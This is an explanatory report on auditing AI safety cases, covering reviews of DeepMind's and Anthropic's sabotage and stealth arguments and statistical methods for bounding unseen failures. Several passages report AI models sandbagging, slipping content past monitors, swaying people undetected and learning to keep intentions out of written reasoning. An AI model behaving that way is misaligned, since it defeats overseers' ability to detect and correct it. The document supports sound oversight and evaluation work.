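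DeepMind had labelled its support for the premise "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found a short paragraph of analogy and no examples. They also questioned whether a model needs both stealth and awareness to cause harm. A model with stealth but no awareness might get the information it lacks from its instructions or from documents that staff give it. One with awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. If either ability can be enough for harm, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both, whereas in its argument, lacking one was enough.

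### Grading the evidence

For each claim C and body of evidence E, the reviewers asked whether E was more likely if C was true than if it was false, as measured by the ratio P(E | C) / P(E | not C). When the ratio is close to 1, E is little evidence for or against C. The reviewers thought the estimates were too subjective and the tests too closely related to justify publishing numbers, so they used five grades running from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

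DeepMind ran eleven tests of situational awareness. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without editing a configuration file. A model might fail these because it lacks situational awareness, or because it is bad with tools or gives up easily, so it would be fairly likely to fail whether or not it had that awareness. The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful evidence. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other, it had to get prohibited content past a monitor.

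Two graders rated the evidence as moderate for the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth or the tested forms of awareness on DeepMind's tasks. They rated the evidence as weak for the claims that matter in deployment, which are that the model lacks the stealth and awareness it would need in real use. The graders found that the exercise made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they did not find the grades directly useful.

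### Three counter-cases

In the first counter-case, the reviewers argued that DeepMind could not rest its claim on behavioural tests because the model might have been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), which DeepMind had acknowledged but not ruled out. The reviewers added that safety engineers usually want failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that can cause severe harm, and that no known method can show a probability that low by testing a black box.

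The second concerned human oversight. DeepMind had not specified who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut it down. AI systems also produce more than people can read, and many copies of one model may fail in the same way. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without being detected.

The third was that even good tests of a product are weak evidence about the organisation that runs it. Results for one version may not hold for the next. The model might interfere with the software that tests it. Commercial pressure might weaken oversight, and DeepMind had described no body with the authority to resist that pressure. The reviewers were applying a norm from aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where a manufacturer must also show that its processes and staff are adequate.

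None of the counter-cases shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, as the reviewers acknowledge. They call DeepMind's top-level claim clear, its evaluations thoughtful and its decision to open-source them commendable. They also find the case unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses, and they regard its gaps as typical of the field.

The reviewers also acknowledge the audit's limits. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, yet they judged it by the standard for deployment, which may be harsh. Some of them had never worked on a safety case before. They completed only one round of criticism, and with closer contact they might have sent the case back early and asked for the missing documents. When they reread their first notes at the end, they found several doubts they had not developed, including whether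 the model would be inclined to scheme at all. The audit was also late. DeepMind had expected its case to hold for immediate successors within four months, but the review came out almost a year after the case.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had much better access to a developer but has mostly worked from the developer's own list. Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue, much as a safety case does, that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) graded the reasoning and information behind each major claim about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier draft of the review raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the review listed 3 significant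 issues and 9 minor ones, a few of them new.

The most useful discovery came from a list of assumptions that METR expected to rely on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for writing out reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour. Such penalties might teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning, where Anthropic was looking for them. Anthropic first replied that such penalties had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that they might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reader of the finished report could not have discovered this, and Anthropic had apparently not known it before METR asked.

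METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, again agreed with the conclusion but expressed less confidence in the argument. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. None of them thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, but METR noted that five had first answered more positively and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

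In the same review, METR noticed that the 2026 report omitted an assumption from the 2025 report. The earlier report had depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since a rival with weaker safeguards might give the model better opportunities for sabotage. METR could find the gap because it could compare the two reports. It dropped eight issues after Anthropic's revisions, but this was not one of them.

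METR was less demanding about the list of hazards. Anthropic listed nine pathways to catastrophe in 2025 and eight in 2026, after dropping leaks that sabotage the developer. Both times METR agreed that low risk on the listed pathways meant low risk of sabotage overall, and raised no significant issue with that step. METR may well have been right, but neither review describes an independent attempt to draw up the list. METR came closer to that in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which it ran its own assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

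In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument, made in a risk report, that automating research and development posed a very low risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Not every report gets an outside review. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, could have requested one for the August 2026 report but had not.

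### Access and the power to publish

The terms of these reviews have varied widely. In the 2025 review, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, to test whether the answers were true, but it managed only one interview. For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic could redact sensitive passages and veto publication, but it used these powers only to have METR reword one minor issue. By October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff had company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, such as for customer data.

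OpenAI has kept tighter control over what outside evaluators publish. Its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. That summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, and they found several vulnerabilities. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public got a broad summary, and that the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

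In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and a second assessment will cover monitoring.
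- Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's terms are the best documented. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI working on four agreed claims. One is that training gave models no incentive for subversion. The staff may talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though they can suggest others. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to conceal data merely because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only when OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose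 the refusal, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Review | What the reviewers could examine | Subject | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues on DeepMind, April 2026 | Public documents and one clarification | The whole published case | DeepMind could comment on a draft |
| METR on Anthropic, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, written and spoken answers | Anthropic's sabotage report | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing |
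| METR on Anthropic, March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Anthropic's sabotage report | Anthropic could redact or veto |
| METR inside Anthropic, October 2026 (CNA) | Internal tools and systems | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Limited redactions, no prior approval |
| Apollo inside OpenAI, agreed November 2026 (Mowshowitz) | Selected models, data and approved staff | Four agreed claims | Redaction of confidential material, and attestation for what staff say |

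An agreed scope especially limits auditors who are looking for omissions. Apollo can find defeaters for the four claims it was given, but looking for a fifth that OpenAI should have made is outside its scope. Transluce comes closest to auditing for gaps, but it covers only gaps in a set of tests, and it will not be able to tell the public what it finds about models OpenAI uses only internally. METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something narrower.

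Restrictions on conversation matter for the same reason. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said of interviews with staff, "They help you find your blind spots." An engineer's complaint to a colleague about a broken monitor is the sort of evidence that never reaches a safety case. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that a review is not truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what the reviewers investigate. That seems right, but a restricted assessor with access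 to training data may still find more than a wholly independent one who has only a published paper.

### Whether auditors miss what developers miss

Even an auditor with full access and freedom to investigate might overlook the same hazards as the developer. METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some of its main funders have links to the effective altruism movement, as El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* describes. METR takes no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees, although the companies give it free use of their models. This policy guards against financial pressure, but it doesn't stop people who trained in the same places and worry about the same scenarios from overlooking the same hazards.

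Auditors may also miss hazards because of the tools they use. Mother Jones reported that after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, researchers from METR and another nonprofit had six days on site at OpenAI and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. If those agents resemble the systems under investigation, they may overlook similar things.

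The DeepMind review allows a rough test of whether outsiders notice different problems. Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters and credit DeepMind with having already raised ten, all of which concern the strength of its oversight or its tests. Six of the ten new ones concern the breadth of the top-level claim or the premise that severe harm needs both abilities. So the outsiders did notice different problems, in the part of the argument that determines which hazards count.

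This is only one audit, and its authors were not neutral about the method, since Bloomfield helped devise Assurance 2.0. The reviewers had already raised many of the doubts when they first read the case, a week after studying the method, and those with more experience of AI and safety assurance found more. The choice of auditors may therefore matter more than the procedure. A team that included safety engineers from other industries, or the pharmacy's counter staff, would probably share fewer of the developer's habits.

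Showing that audits reliably find omissions would require measuring the share they miss. A developer could remove every trace of some serious hazards from a copy of its hazard log and argument, then count how many an audit finds. This test would overstate how well auditors find omissions, because the developer can remove only hazards that somebody has already thought of. Two teams could also audit the same case without speaking to each other. If they kept finding different omissions, many more would probably remain, but close agreement would be reassuring only if the teams had different backgrounds.

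The most convincing test of an audit would use failures that occur in deployment rather than ones selected for the test. Before a system went into use, auditors would file a dated list of hazards missing from its safety case. After a year, an outsider would sort the system's incidents by whether the hazard behind each was on the developer's list, only on the auditors' list, or on neither list. Barrett and colleagues and METR don't report such counts, and collecting them would require the developer to disclose all its incidents.

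## Bounding the risk from failures nobody has seen

A safety case will leave some hazards off its list, however many people audit it. A developer can still estimate how often unlisted failures will happen, because a large sample of real use will probably contain a few of them. The developer can also limit the harm a failure does, whatever its cause.

### When reviewers find no failures

Suppose reviewers read n sessions with the pharmacy's assistant, picked at random, and find nothing wrong in any of them. If p is the probability that a session contains a failure, the probability of n clean sessions in a row is (1 − p)^n. A high p would make such a clean sample very unlikely. By convention, statisticians reject any p that would give it less than a 5% chance, so the largest p they allow satisfies:

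(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 10,000 sessions without a failure, the pharmacy chain could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3 sessions in 10,000 contain one. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty samples of 10,000 sessions would contain no failures. It is not the probability that the claim is true.

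The rule covers failures that nobody has described, provided that the reviewers would recognise one. But to support a claim of at most one failure in a million sessions, they must read three million sessions and find no failures. If they find a single failure in n sessions, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

### Types of failure seen exactly once

Real samples are rarely clean. Reviewers who read 10,000 sessions would find some types of failure many times and others once or twice. The chain would then want to know the missing mass, which is the probability that the next session contains a type of failure the reviewers have not seen. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on this problem in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. The Good-Turing estimate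 is very simple:

missing mass ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of sessions)

If the reviewers saw 18 types of failure exactly once in 10,000 sessions, the estimated chance that a new session contains a type they did not see is 18/10,000, or 0.18%. At a million sessions a year, about 1,800 would contain such a failure.

The estimate works because types seen once are the ones that the reviewers nearly missed. A type with probability p turns up exactly once in n sessions with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). The estimate's average value is the sum of this over all types, divided by n, or the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1). The same type is absent from all n sessions with probability (1 − p)^n, so the average missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)^n. The first sum is only slightly larger than the second, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

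*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends the estimate to developers deciding whether to release software after a beta test, and calls it a conservative upper bound on the chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect. The estimate is an upper bound only on average. In the paper's simulation of a program with 20 bugs, each affecting 5% of users, the estimate after 25 encounters averaged 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of samples.

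A safety case should therefore add a margin for chance. Another 10,000 sessions might easily have produced 12 or 25 types seen only once, so the chain should use a figure near 0.3%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives a worst-case mean squared error of about 0.61/n, or a typical error of 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 sessions. An error that large would far exceed an estimate of 0.18%, but it arises only when a large share of the sample consists of types seen once.

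The estimate also depends on who produces the sessions. Software engineers use the same estimate in fuzzing, in which a program feeds millions of random inputs to another program to try to make it crash. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that the result describes the fuzzer's inputs, not the behaviour of users. Likewise, a count taken from an auditing agent's invented customers describes those customers, not real ones. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate from situations that a machine-learning system has never encountered to those it has encountered too seldom to handle reliably.

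### How low a failure rate testing can show

The most often quoted requirement in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this is less extreme than it sounds. It still leaves about a 10% chance that a given critical system will fail catastrophically at least once across 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

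Nobody can demonstrate such a rate by testing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would have to run it for 1.14 million years to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years.

Fixing faults as they are found does not help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examined, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed its first six bugs. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the aviation requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years. The search takes so long because the common faults appear early, leaving rare ones that hardly ever cause a failure. Littlewood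 and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but run quickly in tests. A system with one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years. An AI company can do something similar by running thousands of test conversations in parallel. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that as computers made huge tests practical, the weak point became the test oracle, which is whatever decides if each result is right. A pharmacist can judge perhaps a few hundred conversations a day. If a second model judges a billion, the safety case can be no more reliable than that model.

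They also complained that people quoted them as having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had not, because what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence available. Testing could readily support the pharmacy's target of 1 wrong dose in 20,000 answers, but it could not support a claim that the assistant will cause no more than one death in a billion sessions.

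### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance. They may know how carefully a team built a system and how similar systems have behaved, and Bayesian inference lets them combine such beliefs with test results. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini worked out what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude after t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of a further t hours without one is:

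t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure thus has even odds of running for another thousand without failure. An observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, must already more or less believe before testing that the system will run that long.

This makes the prior belief very important, but people find it hard to state one precisely. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the parts of the prior that the evidence supports, and the calculation assumes the worst about the rest. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gave an early formal treatment.

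Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the pharmacy's sessions contain a serious failure, and will say nothing more. The chain wants to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000. The least favourable reading of the assessor's belief puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, where the claim is false but a long clean run is still fairly likely. After n clean sessions, confidence in the claim is then at least:

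0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)^n / [0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)^n]

This confidence is about 96% after 10,000 clean sessions and about 99% after 30,000. Under the rule of three, reaching 95% would take 30,000 sessions. Most of the extra confidence comes from the assessor's initial opinion. If the assessor had been only 50% sure at the start, 10,000 clean sessions would give only 71%.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) measures how much more evidence this caution requires. An ordinary Bayesian who starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also succeed. The conservative method, which uses only a few facts from the same starting belief, needs between 39,294 and 46,861. With some starting beliefs, after a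 single failure no number of later successes would be enough. Salako and Muhammad consider this fair because it shows how little the assessor had claimed to know.

They also stress that the method is conservative only relative to the beliefs the assessor supplies. The makers of a reactor's protection system may have decades of experience with similar equipment to support those beliefs. It is much less clear what could justify being 90% sure about a new language model before testing it, and developers who are biased towards their own product might well supply too high a number.

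These calculations usually treat test results as independent, which they often are not. Ten thousand test questions from the same template may amount to little more than one question asked many times. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that if an assessor allows for correlation and has only weak evidence, a long run of tests without failures can eventually lower conservative confidence in the system.

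### Hard cases for the count

The figure of 0.18% depends on several conditions, and the pharmacy could easily break each of them.

The estimate describes future sessions only if they resemble the sampled ones. If the reviewers took their sample in June, it would contain few questions about flu. Suppose 5% of winter sessions are of a kind absent from the sample, and 1 in 50 of those goes wrong in a new way. This adds 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, more than half the original estimate. The chain can reduce the problem by sampling all year and counting each group of users separately, but it cannot sample customers it does not yet have. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software, whose reliability can differ greatly from one site to another.

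The reviewers must also be able to recognise a failure. If they mark the conversation about the heart tablets as acceptable, they will do the same with every similar one, so a sample of ten million would be no better at revealing this kind of failure than one of 10,000. The rule of three also depends on reviewers recognising failures.

The estimate depends on how reviewers sort failures into types, even if they spot every failure. Suppose 12 of the 18 types seen once involve comments on something the customer mentioned in passing. A reviewer who treats these as one type seen 12 times is left with 6 types seen once, and the estimate falls from 0.18% to 0.06% although the assistant has not changed. The chain should therefore write down its sorting rules before anyone reads a session, and an assessor should repeat the sorting independently.

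The count also ignores severity. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that it treats a crash on the sign-in screen and a cosmetic glitch alike. If one session in a million leads to a death in a way nobody has imagined, a sample of 10,000 sessions has a 1% chance of including such a case, but with a million sessions a year the chain should expect about one death annually. The chain could count serious failures separately, but it would probably find none. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 sessions, or 300 a year, which is correct but too loose to reassure anyone.

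Finally, the assistant may change while reviewers are still collecting sessions. If the AI company updates the model after 6,000 sessions, the sample will combine sessions from two different systems and won't accurately represent either. Starting again leaves at most 4,000 sessions. When a tester finds a failure and fixes it, restarting the count at zero is less cautious than keeping the failure in the record and giving the repair no credit, according to a result by Littlewood and Wright that Salako and Muhammad cite. Even keeping the failure in the record may be too optimistic, because a bad repair can make a system worse. A good repair can also let users reach parts of the system that nobody has tried. If a fault has always stopped customers at the payment page, reviewers can't learn what happens after payment until someone repairs it.

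### Forecasting behaviours that somebody has named

AI researchers have found ways to estimate much rarer events than a sample of sessions would reveal, but somebody has to specify the event first. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, wanted to predict from about a thousand test queries whether a model would do something dangerous in a deployment with many more. One of their examples was giving instructions for making a hazardous chemical. They worked as follows:

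1. For each test query, they measured the probability that the model would show the behaviour. A model that refuses nearly every time may still comply once in 5,000 attempts.
2. They took the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. They converted each probability p to −log(−log p). On this scale, the highest values rise in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries.
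4. They extended the line to the size of the deployment and read off the probability for the worst query to expect there.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their tests of this kind, their method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. They tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, while popular models answer billions of queries. They also did not study what happens when users' queries change.

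Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the number of samples needed for the measurement in the first step in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the alteration. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and the normal model is 5,000 times less likely to write those answers, the normal model's rate is about 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of that size from 500 samples.

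They also found that testing a single wording of a question is an unreliable way to estimate risk. The model Phi-4 had an estimated 5-in-a-trillion chance of answering one harmful question, but the chance rose to 1.5 in 1,000 when they reworded the question without trying to trick the model. The method requires access to the model's weights, so the AI company could use it but the pharmacy chain could not.

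Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, though only for small models and outputs of a single word or word fragment. Their method splits a very rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies the probabilities. They found that the best method depends on which errors are worse. For a safety case, an underestimate is usually worse, so a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable to one that is closer on average.

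All three teams had to define the behaviour, with a keyword, a target output or a judge, before they could measure it. Angell and colleagues estimated rates of sycophancy, so their method might have shown how often a model congratulates people who stop taking their tablets. But somebody would first have had to think of sycophancy as a danger and write suitable questions. Good-Turing estimation can be used without naming the failure, but it gives little information about failures that happen much less than once in the number of sessions reviewed.

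### Limiting the harm whatever the cause

If nobody can show that an unlisted catastrophe is rare enough, the remaining option is to limit the harm it could do, for example by restricting the system's authority. Suppose the pharmacy's ordering system refuses to send any customer more than one pack of a painkiller in a week. This stops the duplicate order that the assistant placed because of a slow reply. It would also stop a duplicate caused by prompt injection, a confused customer or a software update, even if the engineers who wrote the limit had thought of none of these. The ordering system has to enforce the limit, because an instruction to the assistant would fail whenever the assistant ignored it.

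Narrow operating limits work in a similar way. In nuclear plants, engineers define safe ranges for a few quantities such as pressure, temperature and flow. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a region a viability domain. A protection system can keep the reactor inside this domain without a detailed model of the core. The pharmacy could restrict its assistant to adults, to 50 common products and to hours when a pharmacist is on duty.

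Staged exposure limits how many people a new failure can reach before somebody notices it. The formula for an observer with no prior opinion shows why the steps need to be small. After 10,000 sessions without a serious failure, the chance of getting through another 1,000 without one is 10,000/11,000, or 91%. The chance falls to 50% for another 10,000 sessions and 1% for another million. An operator who wanted a 90% chance of avoiding serious failure at each stage could increase its total sessions by only about 11% each time, and would need 44 stages to get from 10,000 sessions to a million. Few companies would wait that long, so in practice they rely on other evidence or accept more risk. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society might openly accept weaker requirements early in a system's life. They regard this as a political decision about acceptable risk, and prefer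 it to claiming more than the technical evidence supports.

Staging works only if failures show up while the stage is still small. The woman who stopped her heart tablets might fall ill three months later, after the chain had opened the assistant to everyone. Other failures appear only at scale. If the assistant recommends the same cough medicine to a million people, the shops may run out, which wouldn't happen with a thousand.

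### A simple guard for a complex system

Engineers can also put a simpler component, called a guard or monitor, between the complex system and the world. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) base their approach on this idea in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They believe nobody understands machine-learning components well enough to vouch for them, so the safety case should depend on those components as little as possible. They recommend surrounding them with simpler parts, some of which engineers can analyse completely, and adding further layers in case a guard fails.

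Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this "dependability" perspective with a "trustworthiness" perspective, in which developers try to make the AI itself safe through careful training, fine-tuning and built-in guardrails. They see the two as ends of a spectrum. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, they complain that the company and government frameworks they examined rely on weak methods such as red teaming and then adjust the model. They compare this approach to a fox guarding a henhouse.

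A very simple guard has a statistical advantage too. Suppose the assistant attempts an excessive order once in every 1,000 orders, and engineers are 98% sure that the few lines of code enforcing the weekly limit contain no fault at all. A faultless guard never fails. Even if a faulty one failed every time the assistant did, the probability of an excessive order getting through would be at most:

1/1,000 × 2/100 = 1/50,000

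This argument does not require an estimate of how often the assistant and the guard would fail together, which is normally the hardest part of such a calculation. It would not work for the program that checks doses, because that program missed 2 of the 200 wrong figures in testing, which shows it has faults.

Many guards cannot be that simple. A driverless car's guard has to locate other vehicles, which may require machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and suggest adding layers of simpler or different guards, each monitoring the one before, until the last layer is conventional engineering. They also propose very narrow operating limits, or "micro-ODDs", to reduce the trust placed in AI perception. For general-purpose models they put more weight on resilience, the ability to recover after a failure, but note that this does not directly apply where the harm would be irreversible.

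### Guards with their own omissions

The people who wrote the rule that a guard enforces may have overlooked something. The pharmacy's limit might apply to each product by name. A customer could then order a pack of paracetamol and two cold remedies that also contain it, and receive a dangerous amount without breaking the rule. The engineers would be right that their code had no faults, but they would have written it for the wrong requirement, as in the aircraft accidents that Bloomfield and Rushby describe.

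Guards can also create hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby note that if engineers add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay, they must then consider what happens when that system fails. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite the Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. Its makers had not dealt with the danger of a single sensor fault. In the pharmacy, a limit on allergy tablets could prevent a customer who has lost hers from getting more.

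This objection weakens the case for guards but doesn't defeat it. A weekly limit written in a few lines of code has far fewer ways to go wrong than a language model, and a team can run a HAZOP on it in an afternoon. This advantage shrinks as the guard becomes more complex. A guard that can judge whether medical advice is sensible is probably another language model with its own unlisted failures.

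The other objection is that each limit the chain adds takes away something customers want. The safest assistant would refuse to discuss medicines, and nobody would use it. Managers will press to relax the limits after a few months without an accident, and they will sometimes be right, since customers who get no answer from the pharmacy may go to a worse source.

Limits on authority also do not prevent harm from bad advice. The ordering system can block a second pack of painkillers, but it cannot stop a woman from giving up her heart tablets after the assistant has congratulated her. Passing every conversation that mentions a prescribed medicine to a pharmacist would have protected her. But a large share of the people who ask a pharmacy for advice already take prescribed medicine, so pharmacists would still have to answer many of the questions the chain bought the assistant to handle.

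## Why separate protections fail together

The pharmacy chain estimated 1 wrong dose in 100,000 answers by multiplying the model's error rate (1 in 1,000) by the checking program's miss rate (1 in 100). This calculation holds for the test because the pharmacists measured the miss rate on the model's own mistakes. If they had tested the program on wrong doses they invented, they might have found that it missed only 1 in 1,000 and would then have claimed 1 wrong dose in a million answers. The true rate would still be 1 in 100,000, because the model tends to make the mistakes that the program misses.

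### Common causes, cascades and coincidences

A common-cause failure occurs when two or more protections fail for the same reason. If the assistant and the checking program look up doses in the same leaflets, and a manufacturer misprints a dose, the assistant gives the wrong dose and the program approves it. Mechanical systems have the same problem. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

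In a cascading failure, the failure of one protection causes the next to fail. For example, the checking program might crash, so the website sends every answer to a pharmacist for approval. With 400 answers in the queue, the pharmacist starts approving them without reading them. In a coincidence, unrelated faults overlap. For example, the checking program might be down for maintenance when the model confuses two products.

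An incident log may record all three failures as a wrong dose that got past two protections, but they need different fixes. More reliable parts make coincidences rarer. The chain could stop the cascade by taking the assistant offline whenever the checking program crashes. Neither step would help with the misprint, for which the chain would need a second source of doses.

### What a small shared cause costs

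Engineers often estimate the effect of common causes with the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of each protection's failures that come from a cause which also defeats the other. If each protection fails with probability Q, then:

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidences. Take two protections that each fail once in 1,000 demands. If they are independent, β is zero and they fail together once in a million demands. If β is 5%, the sum is:

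0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.000050 + 0.0000009 ≈ 51 in a million

Joint failure is thus about 51 times as likely as the independent estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. The usual ways to improve a system then achieve much less than expected:

| Design | Joint failures per million demands if independent | Joint failures per million demands if β is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Two protections, each failing once in 1,000 | 1 | 51 |
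| Two protections, each failing once in 10,000 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Three protections, each failing once in 1,000, with the same cause defeating all three | 0.001 | 50 |

Adding the third protection gains almost nothing. Cutting β from 5% to 1% would reduce the original pair's joint failures from 51 to 11 in a million.

Choosing β is hard. For pumps and valves, engineers can base it on records of how similar equipment has failed, but a new language model and its checking program have no such history. A single number also obscures how much more dangerous some inputs are than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, raised this objection to an earlier model that relied on one correlation factor, and worked out what happens when difficulty varies between inputs.

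### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that different teams write to the same specification. The teams never communicate and the programs share no code, so it seems natural to expect independent failures. To see why this is wrong, let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that such teams might write that fail on input x. The argument has three steps:

1. On a given input x, two programs chosen at random both fail with probability θ(x)².
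2. Over all the inputs that users send, the probability of joint failure is therefore the average of θ².
3. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance.

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the estimate that assumes the programs fail independently. The variance is never negative, so on average such programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

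Suppose 1% of inputs are hard and make each of two programs fail half the time, while the rest never cause a failure. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail on 0.005² of inputs, or 25 in a million. They actually both fail on one-quarter of the hard 1%, or 2,500 in a million, which is 100 times higher. Once one program has failed, the input must be a hard one, so the other program has a 50% chance of failing too.

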